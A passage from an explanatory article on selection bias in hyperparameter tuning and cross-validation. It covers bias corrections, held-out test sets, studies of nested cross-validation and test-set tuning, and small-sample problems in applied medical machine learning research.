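| Data | Classifier | Best score | Corrected | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 1,000 features, no signal | Shrunken centroids | 38.4% | 51.1% | 50% |
| 40 cases, 1,000 features, no signal | Nearest neighbours | 43.0% | 57.7% | 50% |
| 40 cases, 1,000 features, signal | Shrunken centroids | 10.6% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
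| 40 cases, 1,000 features, signal | Nearest neighbours | 20.0% | 29.7% | 25.1% |
| 400 cases, 100 features, no signal | Nearest neighbours | 47.3% | 52.4% | 50% |
| 400 cases, 100 features, signal | Nearest neighbours | 29.1% | 30.5% | 28.4% |

The correction was too large for nearest neighbours. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suspect that folds of only four cases were the cause, but the estimate was also nearly twice the true bias with 400 cases and no signal. The formula itself can explain the overestimate. Each fold has only 1/K of the data, so its scores are √K times as noisy as the overall scores. If all settings are equally good and their noise is independent, the lowest score in a fold is √K times as far below the true error as the lowest overall score. The formula then gives √K − 1 times the true bias, which is 2.2 times with ten folds and 1.2 times with five. In the simulations with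 40 cases and no signal, the ratio for nearest neighbours was 2.1 with ten folds and 1.3 with five. The correction is therefore safer with five folds than with ten.

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix propose another correction, a weighted average of the errors at the different settings, which they describe as a smooth version of the outer loop.

The simplest remedy is a final test set that the analyst puts aside before any tuning and uses once. Unlike the other corrections, it estimates the error of the one tuned model, provided the analyst doesn't refit it afterwards. But it leaves less data for training and tuning, and a small test set gives a noisy estimate. If the hospital sets aside 40 of its 200 patients and the model is wrong for 20% of new patients, the standard error is 0.063, which is larger than the bias of 0.045 in the example with correlated noise. The selection bias also returns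 if the analyst sees a disappointing result, adjusts the settings and tests again on the same set.

### When the bias is small

In larger samples, the selection bias among equally good candidates shrinks along with the standard error of their scores. With a standard error of 0.004 instead of 0.04, the best of 50 independent scores is only 0.009 too low. The upward bias from training on less data can also outweigh the remaining selection bias. In the last row of the table, the best score was slightly too high.

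Schneider and colleagues selected the setting with the best validation accuracy out of 500 and estimated how much lower its accuracy was on new data. The gap was about 3 percentage points for a penalised regression tuned on 500 observations with a single hold-out split, and about 5 for CatBoost, a boosting method. Using five-fold cross-validation repeated five times reduced the gap by 2.8 points on average, and using 5,000 observations reduced it by 2.6.

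An analyst who only wants to choose an algorithm may not need the outer loop. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 tuned classification algorithms on 115 datasets. Picking the algorithm with the best tuned score gave the same choice as the outer loop 62% of the time, and 71% of the time when they considered only the three strongest algorithms. When the choices differed, the difference in accuracy was usually smaller than the error of the accuracy estimates.

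This is good evidence only for algorithms with few settings, because those in the experiment had at most three. Cawley's earlier results with one scale per feature show what can go wrong with more settings. The outer loop also changed the complete rankings. Gradient boosting came first on average by tuned scores, but third with the outer loop, behind random forests and a support vector machine. It had one more setting to tune than either of them, which may have given it a larger bias. Wainer and Cawley therefore don't recommend the shortcut to researchers who want to show that one algorithm beats another.

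In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight neural networks on each of five image and language tasks, with 30 random settings per run. They chose the setting either on a validation set or, in an extreme form of selection, directly on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 2.8 percentage points. The inflation was at most 0.2 points on a task with 60,000 images, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples.

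The rankings hardly changed when every network was tuned on the test set. Three tasks kept the same order, and in each of the other two, a single pair of nearly equal networks swapped places. But when only one network at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a better one. The rankings are therefore reliable only if all the networks get the same amount of tuning on the same data. Fregonara and colleagues also caution that a search that learns from earlier results could overfit more than their random search.

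### What applied studies do

Small samples and weak safeguards are still common in applied work. According to Eve and colleagues, more than half of the most used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 observations. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that most studies had fewer than 100 participants. Researchers frequently selected features on the full dataset before splitting it, which can make pure noise look almost perfectly predictable.

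Two other medical reviews from 2026 report similar problems. In *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, 16 of 30 studies had fewer than 50 patients, and 13 reported their validation inadequately or not at all. *Early Detection of Glottic Cancer Through Machine Learning and Acoustic Voice Analysis* rated the analysis in all 17 assessed studies at high risk of bias. One of those studies reported 100% accuracy with only 30 cancer cases. These figures show how often the conditions for a large selection bias exist, but they don't show how many studies reported a tuned score as their final result.

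The problem extends beyond medicine. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of research on predicting startup success, found that safeguards against optimistic scores were rare. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known language and vision models, including BERT and RoBERTa, whose developers tuned them and reported their accuracy on the same labelled data, often because the official test labels were not public.

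Some small studies do use an outer loop. *A Practical Machine Learning Model for Predicting Neoadjuvant Response* compared 70 classifiers on 112 breast cancer patients and scored each with an outer leave-one-out loop. The loop keeps tuning from biasing each classifier's score, but picking the best of the 70 scores introduces a new bias. If all 70 classifiers had a true error of 20% and their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the lowest error estimate would be about 4.5 percentage points too low. Removing this bias too would require choosing among the classifiers inside the outer loop.
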